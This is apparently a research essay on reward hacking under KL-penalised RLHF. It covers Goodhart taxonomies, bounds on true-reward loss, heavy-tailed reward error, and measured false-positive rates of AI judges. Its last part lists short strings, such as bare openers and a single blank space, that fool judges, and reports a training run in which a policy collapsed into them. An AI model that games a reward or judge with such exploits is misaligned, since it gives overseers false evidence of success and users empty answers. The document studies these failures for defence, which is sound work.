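A limit on distance from the reference policy catches extrapolation if the developer collected the labelled responses from that policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the best case for the limit on this basis in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a *base policy*, their term for the reference. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. A learned reward that generalises well within its training distribution therefore qualifies. From the correlation they derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, provided that training penalises departure from the base policy.

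A correlation is an average, though, so rare exploits barely affect it. If a proxy equals the true reward except on a 1-in-10,000 exploit, which it overrates by ten standard deviations, its correlation with the true reward is still about 0.995. A policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference.

Other recipes weaken the link between the reference policy and the preference data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that trained reward models on a public preference dataset and then used them to optimise an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Such a recipe does not ensure that the labelled responses resemble that model's own. When a developer prompts an off-the-shelf AI judge, there is no preference data from the reference policy at all, so closeness to the reference helps only as far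 as the developer has checked the judge's verdicts on the reference's responses.

### Does error grow with distance?

KL measures how improbable a policy's responses are under the reference, not how unfamiliar they are to the reward model. The ornate synonyms in the previous section added 42 nats to a 500-token response, but the reward model's training data would have included all of those words, so it could rate the text quite accurately. A one-word response may add far fewer nats and resemble nothing that the raters labelled. Errors on unfamiliar responses can also be harmless. If the reward model underrates these responses, training doesn't push the policy to produce them.

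There is some evidence that error is easier to recognise far from the reference. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds, and compared their disagreement on each response with a quality score from a larger reward model. On samples from the reference policy, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05). On responses from a policy trained to attack the first reward model, the correlation was −0.70. The second figure probably overstates the link between distance and error, because the attacking policy was rewarded for finding responses that one model scored highly and the other scored very low. Strange responses that weren't selected this way may be less misleading. The first figure is a bigger problem for the KL limit, because the limit keeps the policy near the reference, where disagreement between reward models gives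 hardly any warning of a bad response.

### Does a missing example leave the reward model wrong?

The weakest part of the coverage argument is the assumption that a reward model's scores are unreliable on responses it has never seen. Nearly every response of a few hundred tokens is new to the reward model, yet reward models rate many of them sensibly. Their accuracy depends on whether they have learned the properties that make a response good or bad. After thousands of comparisons in which the less helpful answer lost, a reward model may well give an empty answer a low score without having seen one.

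Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse the opposite extreme. In their stylised model, a judge overrates a set of bad outputs that the reference rarely produces, and a human label corrects the judge's score only for the exact output labelled. Suppose there are 1,000 such outputs, equally likely and with a combined probability of 1%, and the judge overrates each by two points. The judge's average error on the reference's responses is then only 0.02 points. Raters who label 100,000 of those responses will see a bad output about 1,000 times, but because of repeats they will miss roughly 370 of the 1,000. The missed outputs have a combined probability of about 0.37%, so a policy can produce one of them every time at a KL divergence of only 5.6 nats from the reference.

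Real judges generalise to some extent, but not perfectly. In experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues on drafting clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, reward hacking persisted after a judge was corrected with labels on the reference's own samples. This suggests that missing examples matter in practice, though two tasks are too few to tell how often.

Generalisation can also create errors. A reward model that learns from answers of ordinary length to score longer answers higher will do the same at lengths that no rater has judged.

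### Does training pick out the largest errors?

Training responds to the total score, which is true quality plus error, so an excellent response can outscore an exploit with a larger error. Training also has to sample an exploit before it can reward it. If the policy produces exploits at the same rate as the reference, a run that draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts would sample a 1-in-10,000 exploit about 16 times, but would have only a 15% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit at least once. The chance is higher if partial versions of the exploit also score well, because training can then move the policy toward it in stages.

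Moya and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on what the responses have in common. They derive when wrong answers grow as a share of the answers that a verifier accepts, in a model where training follows the exact gradient of the reward. Part of the gradient always raises this share, more strongly the larger the share already is. But learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also changes the probability of the accepted wrong answers. It may make them more likely, or enough less likely to reverse the growth, so an error that raises the score can still die out in training.

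These objections make the six-step argument less certain but don't reverse it. The argument shows that a KL limit permits some selected errors. Whether a given policy finds them depends on how the reward model generalises, on sampling and on the training dynamics.

### Whether the optimiser counts as an adversary

Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as the case where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their own models, which had up to six billion parameters, were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models strong enough to do it.

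Manheim and Garrabrant mostly describe an agent that has its own goal and takes the other party's metric into account when it acts. One of their subcategories, the *non-causal cobra effect*, is closer to reinforcement learning. The regulator changes the agent's goal to match the metric, and the agent's selection pressure then causes extremal Goodhart or worsens regressional Goodhart. A developer who trains a policy on a proxy reward does roughly this, and the definition doesn't require the policy to deceive anyone.

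*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploiting the reward model is part of the policy's training objective in RLHF, and that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a network's parameters).

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, criticizes the "adversarial" category for being very broad and for being defined in terms of agents, whereas the regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions. Manheim replied that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that reading, "adversarial" describes where the pressure on a proxy comes from, and the other variants describe how the proxy fails.

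When Li and colleagues trained a tiny multiplication model, which can't have had a strategy, with plain SGD and a verifier that accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, that answer displaced all the correct ones and accuracy fell to zero. A simple optimiser is evidently enough to spread an error, but it searches for errors much less thoroughly than a real adversary. Bukharin and colleagues kept training a policy on an ordinary reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. They found clearly overrated responses, meaning ones that this reward model scored above average and a larger one scored near the bottom, on only about 1% of test prompts. Their attacking policy, rewarded for disagreement between two models, produced such responses on every prompt. The over-trained policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

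The choice of definition does not change the KL arithmetic, but it does change which test a developer should trust. If only a capable agent can cause adversarial Goodhart, a developer of small models can reasonably rely on the reward model's average accuracy on the reference policy's responses. If an optimiser is enough, average accuracy is a poor guide for models of any size, because training favours the responses that the reward model overrates, and the developer has to look for those responses within the KL limit. The stricter definition does highlight a further risk. A model that understood how its rewards arise could aim for exploits that present-day training would have to find by chance, so a low rate of exploits in a weak model would be little reassurance about a strong one.

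The evidence favours treating the optimiser as a weak adversary. The term "selected error" fits this view because it implies pressure towards the error but not intent.

### Three hard cases

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In the extremal case, longer answers really are better among the training responses, but the reward model extends the pattern to lengths where it fails. In the causal case, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model credits length itself and a policy can gain by padding. Both can be true of one reward model. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers run past 800 tokens. Raters will have judged plenty of these, so if padding scores well at that length, the error comes from the labels. A policy that always writes such answers can have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, so a KL limit will usually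 permit this selected error. The reference almost never writes answers of 5,000 tokens, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them, and a tight limit can exclude them.

Suppose an AI judge marks a response as correct when it consists of the single word "Solution". This is best classed as a selected error because a KL limit gives little protection against it, although it looks like extrapolation error because the response is unlike anything a developer would normally check. If the reference policy opens with "Solution" once in 20 responses, and would stop straight after it once in 100,000 of those, the probability of the whole response is 1 in 2,000,000. Always giving that response requires a KL divergence of 14.5 nats, which is modest for reinforcement learning. The divergence is this small because the response is so short that only the decision to stop is improbable.

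Multilingual gibberish, a long string of unrelated fragments in several languages, is the clearest extrapolation error of the three. Any ordinary KL limit rules it out, as it does the string that Kwa and colleagues discuss. Short bursts of nonsense are harder to classify. Bukharin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a strong public reward model, gave high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle. The reward for their attacking policy included no KL penalty, so the finding doesn't show whether a penalised policy would also produce such responses. Suppose the burst is ten tokens long, the reference would write a nonsensical token once in 1,000 times at each step, and the burst raises the reward at any of 500 positions. A policy that always includes it has a KL divergence of roughly 63 nats from the reference. A limit of 10 nats rules this out, but the weaker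 penalties that let PPO approach 150 nats do not, so under them the gibberish could also become a selected error.

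## What a small KL divergence guarantees about true quality

A developer who knows nothing about a reward model's errors can still calculate the maximum true reward that a policy could lose within a KL limit. This bound is useful well below one nat, but nearly uninformative at the several nats or more that training usually reaches. Stronger guarantees require assumptions about the errors, mainly about how often very large errors occur.

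### How much true reward a policy can lose

Suppose the true reward is a grade between 0 and 1. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of responses. If the distance is 0.2, no kind of response can become more than 20 percentage points more or less common. The average grade also can't fall by more than the distance. This is because the average grade equals the probability that a random response beats a pass mark drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each pass mark that probability changes by at most the distance.

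For a KL divergence of D nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(D/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds it by √(1 − e^−D). Pinsker's bound is tighter up to 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). It is vacuous from 2 nats on (*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, 2024), because it then allows a loss of 1, the whole scale.

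| Divergence (nats) | Ceiling on loss, Pinsker | Ceiling on loss, Bretagnolle–Huber | Loss from one exploit, always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5 | none | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| 10 | none | 0.99998 | 0.99995 |

The last column gives the loss in a simple case where every response has a true quality of 1, except an exploit that has a quality of 0 and a reference probability of e^−D. A policy that always gives the exploit has a KL divergence of exactly D nats from the reference. At 5 nats this policy loses 0.993, so a better proof couldn't lower the ceiling of 0.997 by much. At small divergences, Pinsker's ceiling is just as close to achievable losses. Raising a worthless answer from 50% to 72% of responses takes 0.10 nats and loses 0.22, the most that Pinsker's inequality allows.

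To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, a developer would have to hold the divergence to 0.02 nats per response. The 500-token response in the first section had a divergence of 10 nats, and some PPO runs approached 150. Even best-of-n with a small n can lose a lot of quality. Mroueh directly bounds its total variation distance from the reference at n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), which is 0.25 for two draws and 0.78 for sixteen. The bound for two draws is reached if half of the reference's answers are worthless and the proxy reward always prefers them, because keeping the higher-scoring of two drafts then makes 75% of the answers worthless.

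The KL divergence that a run reaches varies with the training method, as Lambert notes, and runs with the same divergence can have very different results. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tracked the divergence of Pythia models, a family of open language models, at three sizes. The divergence grew roughly linearly without immediate collapse in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences.

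### How much a score can gain

Mroueh also bounds the change in average reward when the reward has no fixed range, which is realistic for a reward model because its final layer can output any number. The bound requires the reward to be *sub-Gaussian* under the reference policy, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. The average reward can then rise or fall by at most σ√(2D).

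The proof follows from the result of Korbak and colleagues that no policy's penalised reward exceeds β · ln Z. If rewards are measured from the reference's average, this gives, for any policy and any positive β,

gain ≤ β · D + β · ln E[e^(R/β)], with the average taken over the reference policy.

For a sub-Gaussian reward, the last term is at most σ²/(2β). Choosing β = σ/√(2D) minimizes the right-hand side, giving a maximum gain of σ√(2D), which a normally distributed reward reaches exactly. The gain is therefore at most 3.2σ at 5 nats, 4.5σ at 10 nats, and 17σ at 150 nats. If the tail falls off only exponentially, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to D, so the maximum gain it allows grows at least linearly with D.

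Limiting how much the proxy reward can rise doesn't prevent the true reward from falling, but the inequality also applies to the reward model's error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the error is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, a policy within two nats of the reference can have an average error at most two points higher. If that policy's proxy reward has risen by three points, its true reward must have risen by at least one. A developer who knew σ for the error could certify improvements this way.

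The σ in the formula is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the reward model's error, which can be much larger than the standard deviation measured on a sample. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except that it overrates one exploit by ten points, and the reference policy produces that exploit once in 10,000 samples. The standard deviation of the error is 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the formula limits the increase in average error to 0.43 points at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, but a policy that always uses the exploit has that same divergence and raises the average error by ten points. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 2.33, which correctly gives ten points, but finding that value would require already knowing about the exploit.

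Sampling can't remove this difficulty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact reward gain of the best policy under a KL penalty. The gain equals the penalty's weight β times the sum of the divergences in both directions, KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π). The paper also rewrites the gain as a covariance under the reference policy, which a developer can estimate before any training. In its experiments, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were typically enough, although a weak penalty needed more. But a sample of that size will usually miss an exploit that appears in 1 of 10,000 responses, and the estimate then leaves out the exploit's effect.

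The same paper compares real training with the theoretical maximum on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to the maximum at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction of it. If PPO and GRPO are equally inefficient at finding exploits, they usually fall well short of the worst case for exploits at a given KL too, though a better optimiser would come closer to the bounds.

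### When the reward error has a heavy tail

These results depend heavily on the sub-Gaussian assumption. Kwa and colleagues drop it and write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They show that the usefulness of a KL penalty depends on the tail of X.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive a, the probability of exceeding t multiplied by e^(at) grows without limit as t increases. Examples include financial returns and any distribution whose tail shrinks as 1/t². Normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

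Their central theorem is that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit. The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a chosen constant c. Each response above the threshold scores more than t, so this adds at least about c to the average. If p is the reference probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/p). Under a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

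Suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t², and take c = 10. The reference policy then scores above 1,000 on one response in a million. Raising that rate to 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and adds at least ten points to the average score (nearly twenty, because scores above t average 2t). With a threshold of 100,000, the same gain requires raising the rate from one in ten billion to one in 10,000, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats. The table compares this with two light tails.

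| Probability of scoring above t | Nats at t = 100 | Nats at t = 1,000 | Nats at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| e^−t | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| normal, standard deviation 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

When scores are light-tailed, there are ways to add ten points with less KL divergence, but they still need at least 7.6 nats for the exponential tail and 50 for the normal one. With the 1/t² tail, any divergence above zero is enough. A KL penalty can't help at any strength β, because the factor e^(R/β) in the formula for the best policy then has an infinite average under the reference policy, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

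The theorem also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. A model can produce any distribution over texts token by token, and multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor adds no KL divergence beyond what is needed to raise the total probability of those texts.

A policy this close to its reference can hardly change a light-tailed true reward. At 0.0013 nats, a sub-Gaussian true reward can move by at most 0.05σ in either direction. The limit on KL divergence therefore protects true quality as intended, but the policy is hardly better than the reference despite its enormous score. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although their theorem describes a failure to improve, which is milder than the name suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates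 a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm, and proves that the tail of the error determines which occurs. By these definitions, catastrophic Goodhart is the weak form.

### When the error is light-tailed and independent

The companion theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, so weakening the penalty is the right thing to do.

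Suppose true reward and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The best policy then gains 1/β points of true reward and the same amount of error, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. It gains one point of true reward at one nat when β is 1, and ten points at 100 nats when β is 0.1.

Kwa and colleagues show that the contrast isn't specific to KL divergence, because it also appears under a simpler kind of optimisation that draws responses from the reference policy and keeps those with a proxy reward above a threshold. Suppose true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the error has the same distribution, responses that score above 10 have an average true reward of about 5. If the error has the 1/t² tail, the average is only about 0.2, and it falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Because the error's tail is then heavier than the true reward's,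 a very high score almost always comes from a large error, so it is almost no evidence of true quality.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

To find out which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores given by two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. In one test they scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. In the other, Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and Starling scored them.

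Kwa and colleagues compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots and computed the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles at a steady value when data have a heavy tail. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama responses both looked approximately normal, and for the latter the Hill estimator never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a slight skew to the right and an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They give more weight to the Llama responses, since a chat model is a more reasonable reference policy than random tokens, and conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails. Their direct search for high-scoring token strings did not change this conclusion.

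The verdict is reasonable for the part of the distribution that the samples cover. But 16,000 responses reveal almost nothing about events rarer than 1 in 16,000, and a policy that always produces a 1-in-16,000 event can be only about 9.7 nats from the reference. The tests also measure the proxy reward, whereas the theorems concern the error. Light-tailed scores suggest a light-tailed error but don't prove it, because a heavy tail in the error could cancel one in the true reward, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the same view of later models in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, writing that widely used open reward models often appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

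Strictly speaking, no reward model is heavy-tailed. A finite context window allows only finitely many inputs, so the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. If no score exceeds the average by more than ten points, raising the average by one point requires high-scoring responses to make up at least 10% of outputs. Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to that level takes a KL divergence of 1.1 nats, so the gain is not possible at the vanishing divergences of the theorem. However, 1.1 nats is still smaller than the divergence of almost any training run.

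### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that policies with tiny divergence and huge scores exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that training may not arrive at one. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true reward may grow as well.

Training can reward only the responses it samples, so the extreme versions are implausible. A run that draws 160,000 responses from a policy close to the reference has practically no chance of seeing a one-in-ten-billion score. Moderate versions are more plausible. With the 1/t² tail, the highest of 160,000 scores is typically around 400. Increasing the share of responses that score at least 400 to 2.5% would take a KL divergence of 0.18 nats and raise the average score by at least ten points. But a developer who looked at the training log would be unlikely to miss a score of 400 among scores mostly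 below 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by making a reward heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model by GRPO against a small reward model, at β = 1, and used a stronger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true reward. They then raised the small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which stretches the tail without changing the ranking of responses. Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising with divergence, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

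In the same experiments they replaced KL with *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an order α that penalise large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. At orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. For the 1/t² tail, the reason is visible in the arithmetic. At order 2, the divergence of a policy that raises an event from p to q, and otherwise matches the reference, is

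ln( q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p) ).

With p = 1/t² and q = 10/t, the first term is 100 at every threshold, so moving from p to q always gives a divergence of 4.6 nats instead of one that shrinks toward zero.

Their proof that a Rényi limit bounds the proxy gain covers tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but power laws do not. For a tail of 1/t^1.5, the same move has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 1.4 nats when t is 1,000 and only 0.27 when t is 100,000, so the limit again fails to bound the proxy gain.

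The experiments also mix the effect of the tail's shape with the effect of the penalty's strength. Raising scores to the 8th power turns a 2 into 256 while β stays at 1, which makes the penalty far weaker relative to the reward. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β restrains the policy at least as much. The collapse under KL is real, but some of the contrast may come from the strength of the penalty.

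### Light tails without independence

The most doubtful assumption behind the encouraging theorem is that error and true reward are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to fail in practice, and they think the dependence explains the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw. They also allow that heavy tails could explain it, because a stronger search might find them in open reward models, or because the reward models that Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI may have had them.

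Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward isn't enough to guarantee that true reward keeps improving. In a counterexample from the same paper, true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so high scores come almost entirely from that middle range. Kwa and colleagues say true reward approaches zero as selection gets stronger. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the range, because selection still favours responses with higher true reward within it. With either limit, true reward stops improving although every tail is light.

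In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze the case where true reward and error are correlated and jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, the average true reward is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. Their proof assumes that a is larger than b, in which case true reward rises whenever the proxy does. However, the ratio is negative if low-quality responses have large enough positive errors. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a KL divergence of four nats is enough to raise the proxy reward by four points, which lowers the true reward by one.

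A developer would notice a proxy like that, because it correlates negatively with true reward (−0.35) even on the reference policy's own responses. In the jointly normal case, true reward moves in only one direction as KL divergence grows, so a test on ordinary responses shows whether optimizing the proxy will raise or lower it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case with a worse outcome. True reward averages 1 and the error has a 1/t² tail, but the largest errors fall on the worst responses. Among responses with a proxy reward above 20, true reward averages about 0.0025, close to its minimum of zero.

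For true reward to rise and then fall, the relation between proxy and true reward has to change among the highest scores, and a rare exploit is enough to change it. Suppose the reward model gives honest responses exactly their true reward, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One response in 10,000 is an exploit with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −2. On the reference policy's responses, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.997. The best policy at each β behaves as follows.

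| β | Divergence in nats | Proxy reward | True reward | Frequency of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 2.4% |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 2.44 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.75 | −0.75 | 69% |
| 0.33 | 9.1 | 5.96 | −1.93 | 99% |

The first two rows give the useful guarantee. According to the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, when β is large, the change in true reward is close to the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference policy, divided by β. If the two rewards correlate positively under that policy, training with a strong enough KL penalty improves the true reward, whatever exploits exist. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result called "Goldilocks' Law". For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy carrying that much information improves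 on the present level if a KL term constrains the agent enough, but a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with the same proxy.

A developer can't use either result to determine what β is strong enough. In the table, the threshold is about 1, but it depends on the exploit's score and reference probability, which the developer usually doesn't know.

### A judge that says only yes or no

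The theorem about heavy tails never applies to an AI judge that scores answers 0 or 1, because such a reward has the lightest tail possible. Suppose the reference policy answers a hard question correctly once in a million attempts, and once in 10,000 attempts gives an empty answer that the judge accepts by mistake. At β = 0.1, the best policy has a divergence of 5.7 nats. It gives the empty answer 68% of the time and the correct one 0.7% of the time, for a measured success rate of 69%.

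The policy is more accurate than before, since its chance of a correct answer has risen from one in a million to 0.7%, but it is worse for a user who benefits from an honest attempt that fails. If such an attempt is worth 0.5 and an empty answer is worth 0, average quality falls from 0.5 to 0.16. At 5.7 nats, Pinsker's inequality does not limit the loss, and Bretagnolle–Huber allows a loss of up to 0.998.

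## Short strings that fool judges, and whether a policy can reach them

Like the invented judge at the end of the previous section, real AI judges mistakenly accept empty answers, some of them most of the time. Two research groups measured how often this happens, and both saw a policy drift into near-empty answers during training. A KL limit can exclude such an answer only if the reference policy almost never gives it, so the probability of these strings under that policy matters as much as the judges' error rates.

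### Ten near-empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten responses that contain no answer. Four are single characters: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases a model might begin its reasoning with, such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which was also tested in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and one of these responses, and had to reply yes or no. The prompt for general-purpose judges told them to reply no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every yes is an error. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong or empty responses that a judge marks as correct.

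The questions came from two general datasets and three mathematics datasets: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (high-school competition problems) and AIME (a harder competition). The table gives false-positive rates averaged over the ten responses, and the highest rate any one response reached on any one dataset.

| Judge | All five sets | GSM8K | AIME | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
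| LLaMA3-70B | 81% | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 88% | 54% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 4% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 5% | 28% | 58% |
| GPT-o1 | 6% | 18% | 0.4% | 37% |

The proprietary models did better than most of the open ones, but some strings still fooled them often on some datasets. GPT-o1 and Claude 4 both averaged under 1% on one of the general sets. Yet GPT-o1 accepted a bare promise to solve the problem step by step on 37% of GSM8K questions, and Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 58% of MATH questions. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

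An accuracy check on the reference policy's usual responses would not have exposed the problem. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed closely with human graders on 500 responses from a normal language model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also scored 94% on VerifyBench, a public test of judges.

Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge was nearly useless. It then rose sharply, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the response. Without the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero, which fits this explanation, but on one of the general sets it fell only from 62%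 to 50%.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict, and taking the majority of five verdicts, had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 51% to 5% on one general set but rose from 88% to 96% on GSM8K.

The exploit also works with more than ten strings. GPT-4o accepted six close variants of the English phrases on an average of 26% of GSM8K questions. Any estimate of the KL divergence needed to reach the exploit is therefore too high if it is based on a single phrase.

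### The run that collapsed into openers

Zhao and colleagues came across these strings in a failed training run. They were using REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, and the reward was 1 if it answered yes and 0 if it answered no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

The trained model was then given 5,000 further questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94% of them, and with other opening phrases with no answer after them to most of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

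This run is direct evidence that a KL penalty can fail to stop such an exploit, but the penalty was very weak. Its initial coefficient was β = 0.01, at which one point of reward offsets the penalty on 100 nats. The training code also normalised the rewards. If that means scaling them to a standard deviation of one, the gap between a yes and a no grows to at least two points, enough to offset 200 nats.

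Whether a stronger penalty would have worked depends on how often the reference policy gives a bare opener, which we can't tell from the experiment. If the reference gives one once in a million responses, raising the rate to 94% takes a KL divergence of at least 12.8 nats. If it gives one once in 100, it takes at least 4.1 nats.

The gain in reward also depends on how good the reference policy is, because a bare opener replaces answers that would sometimes have been right. Suppose the judge accepts the opener 90% of the time and each reward is 0 or 1. A reference policy that is right half the time gains 0.4 in average reward by switching to the opener, and one that is right a tenth of the time gains 0.8. The table gives the β above which switching is no longer worthwhile.

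| Reference probability of the opener | KL cost of 94% use | Reference right 50% of the time | Reference right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 nats | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On these assumptions, a β of 0.1 would have prevented the collapse if bare openers were very rare under the reference, but might not have if they were only uncommon. It would also have held back any real improvement that was similarly rare. The collapse is therefore evidence against small penalties, but it doesn't show whether a large one would have worked without holding back too much real improvement.

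### Strings that a language model finds natural

We can't tell from ten hand-picked strings how many others would work. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) used an automated search restricted to text to which the judge model assigns high probability. The search typically found hundreds of strings for each judge and benchmark, each one to seven tokens long. Some are ordinary openers or bits of formatting, and others contain pieces of the hidden markup that separates conversation turns.

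Replacing the whole response with a short string produced a false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four benchmarks. The rates in the other two were 69% and 79%.

These rates count the judge as fooled on a question if any string in the pool fools it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the most effective string worked on 33% of questions, the best 70 together on 71%, and the whole pool of 936 on 99.9%. Across all the judges and benchmarks, the median string had a false-positive rate of 30%. A policy earns reward for the one response it gives, so if it settles on a single string, the single-string rate better predicts its reward. To approach the pooled rate, it would have to learn which string works on each question.

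The rates were much lower when the string followed a wrong answer instead of replacing it. The table shows each judge's average across the four benchmarks, and any successful string counts in both columns. Omni-Judge is a specialised mathematics judge built on a Llama model, and Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR is a Qwen model fine-tuned as a judge.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
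|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 6% | 0% |

Some of the fall may come from the test, because several judges were tested on a smaller pool of strings in the second column, and most of them on only 50 questions per benchmark. Without a string, the judges accepted the same wrong answers at most 2% of the time.

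Li, Wu and Liu regard the second column as the more realistic threat and the first as a worst case. The first column may matter more for reinforcement learning than they suggest, because a policy can drop its answer entirely. The collapses in both papers mostly took that form, with bare openers in one and empty responses in the other.

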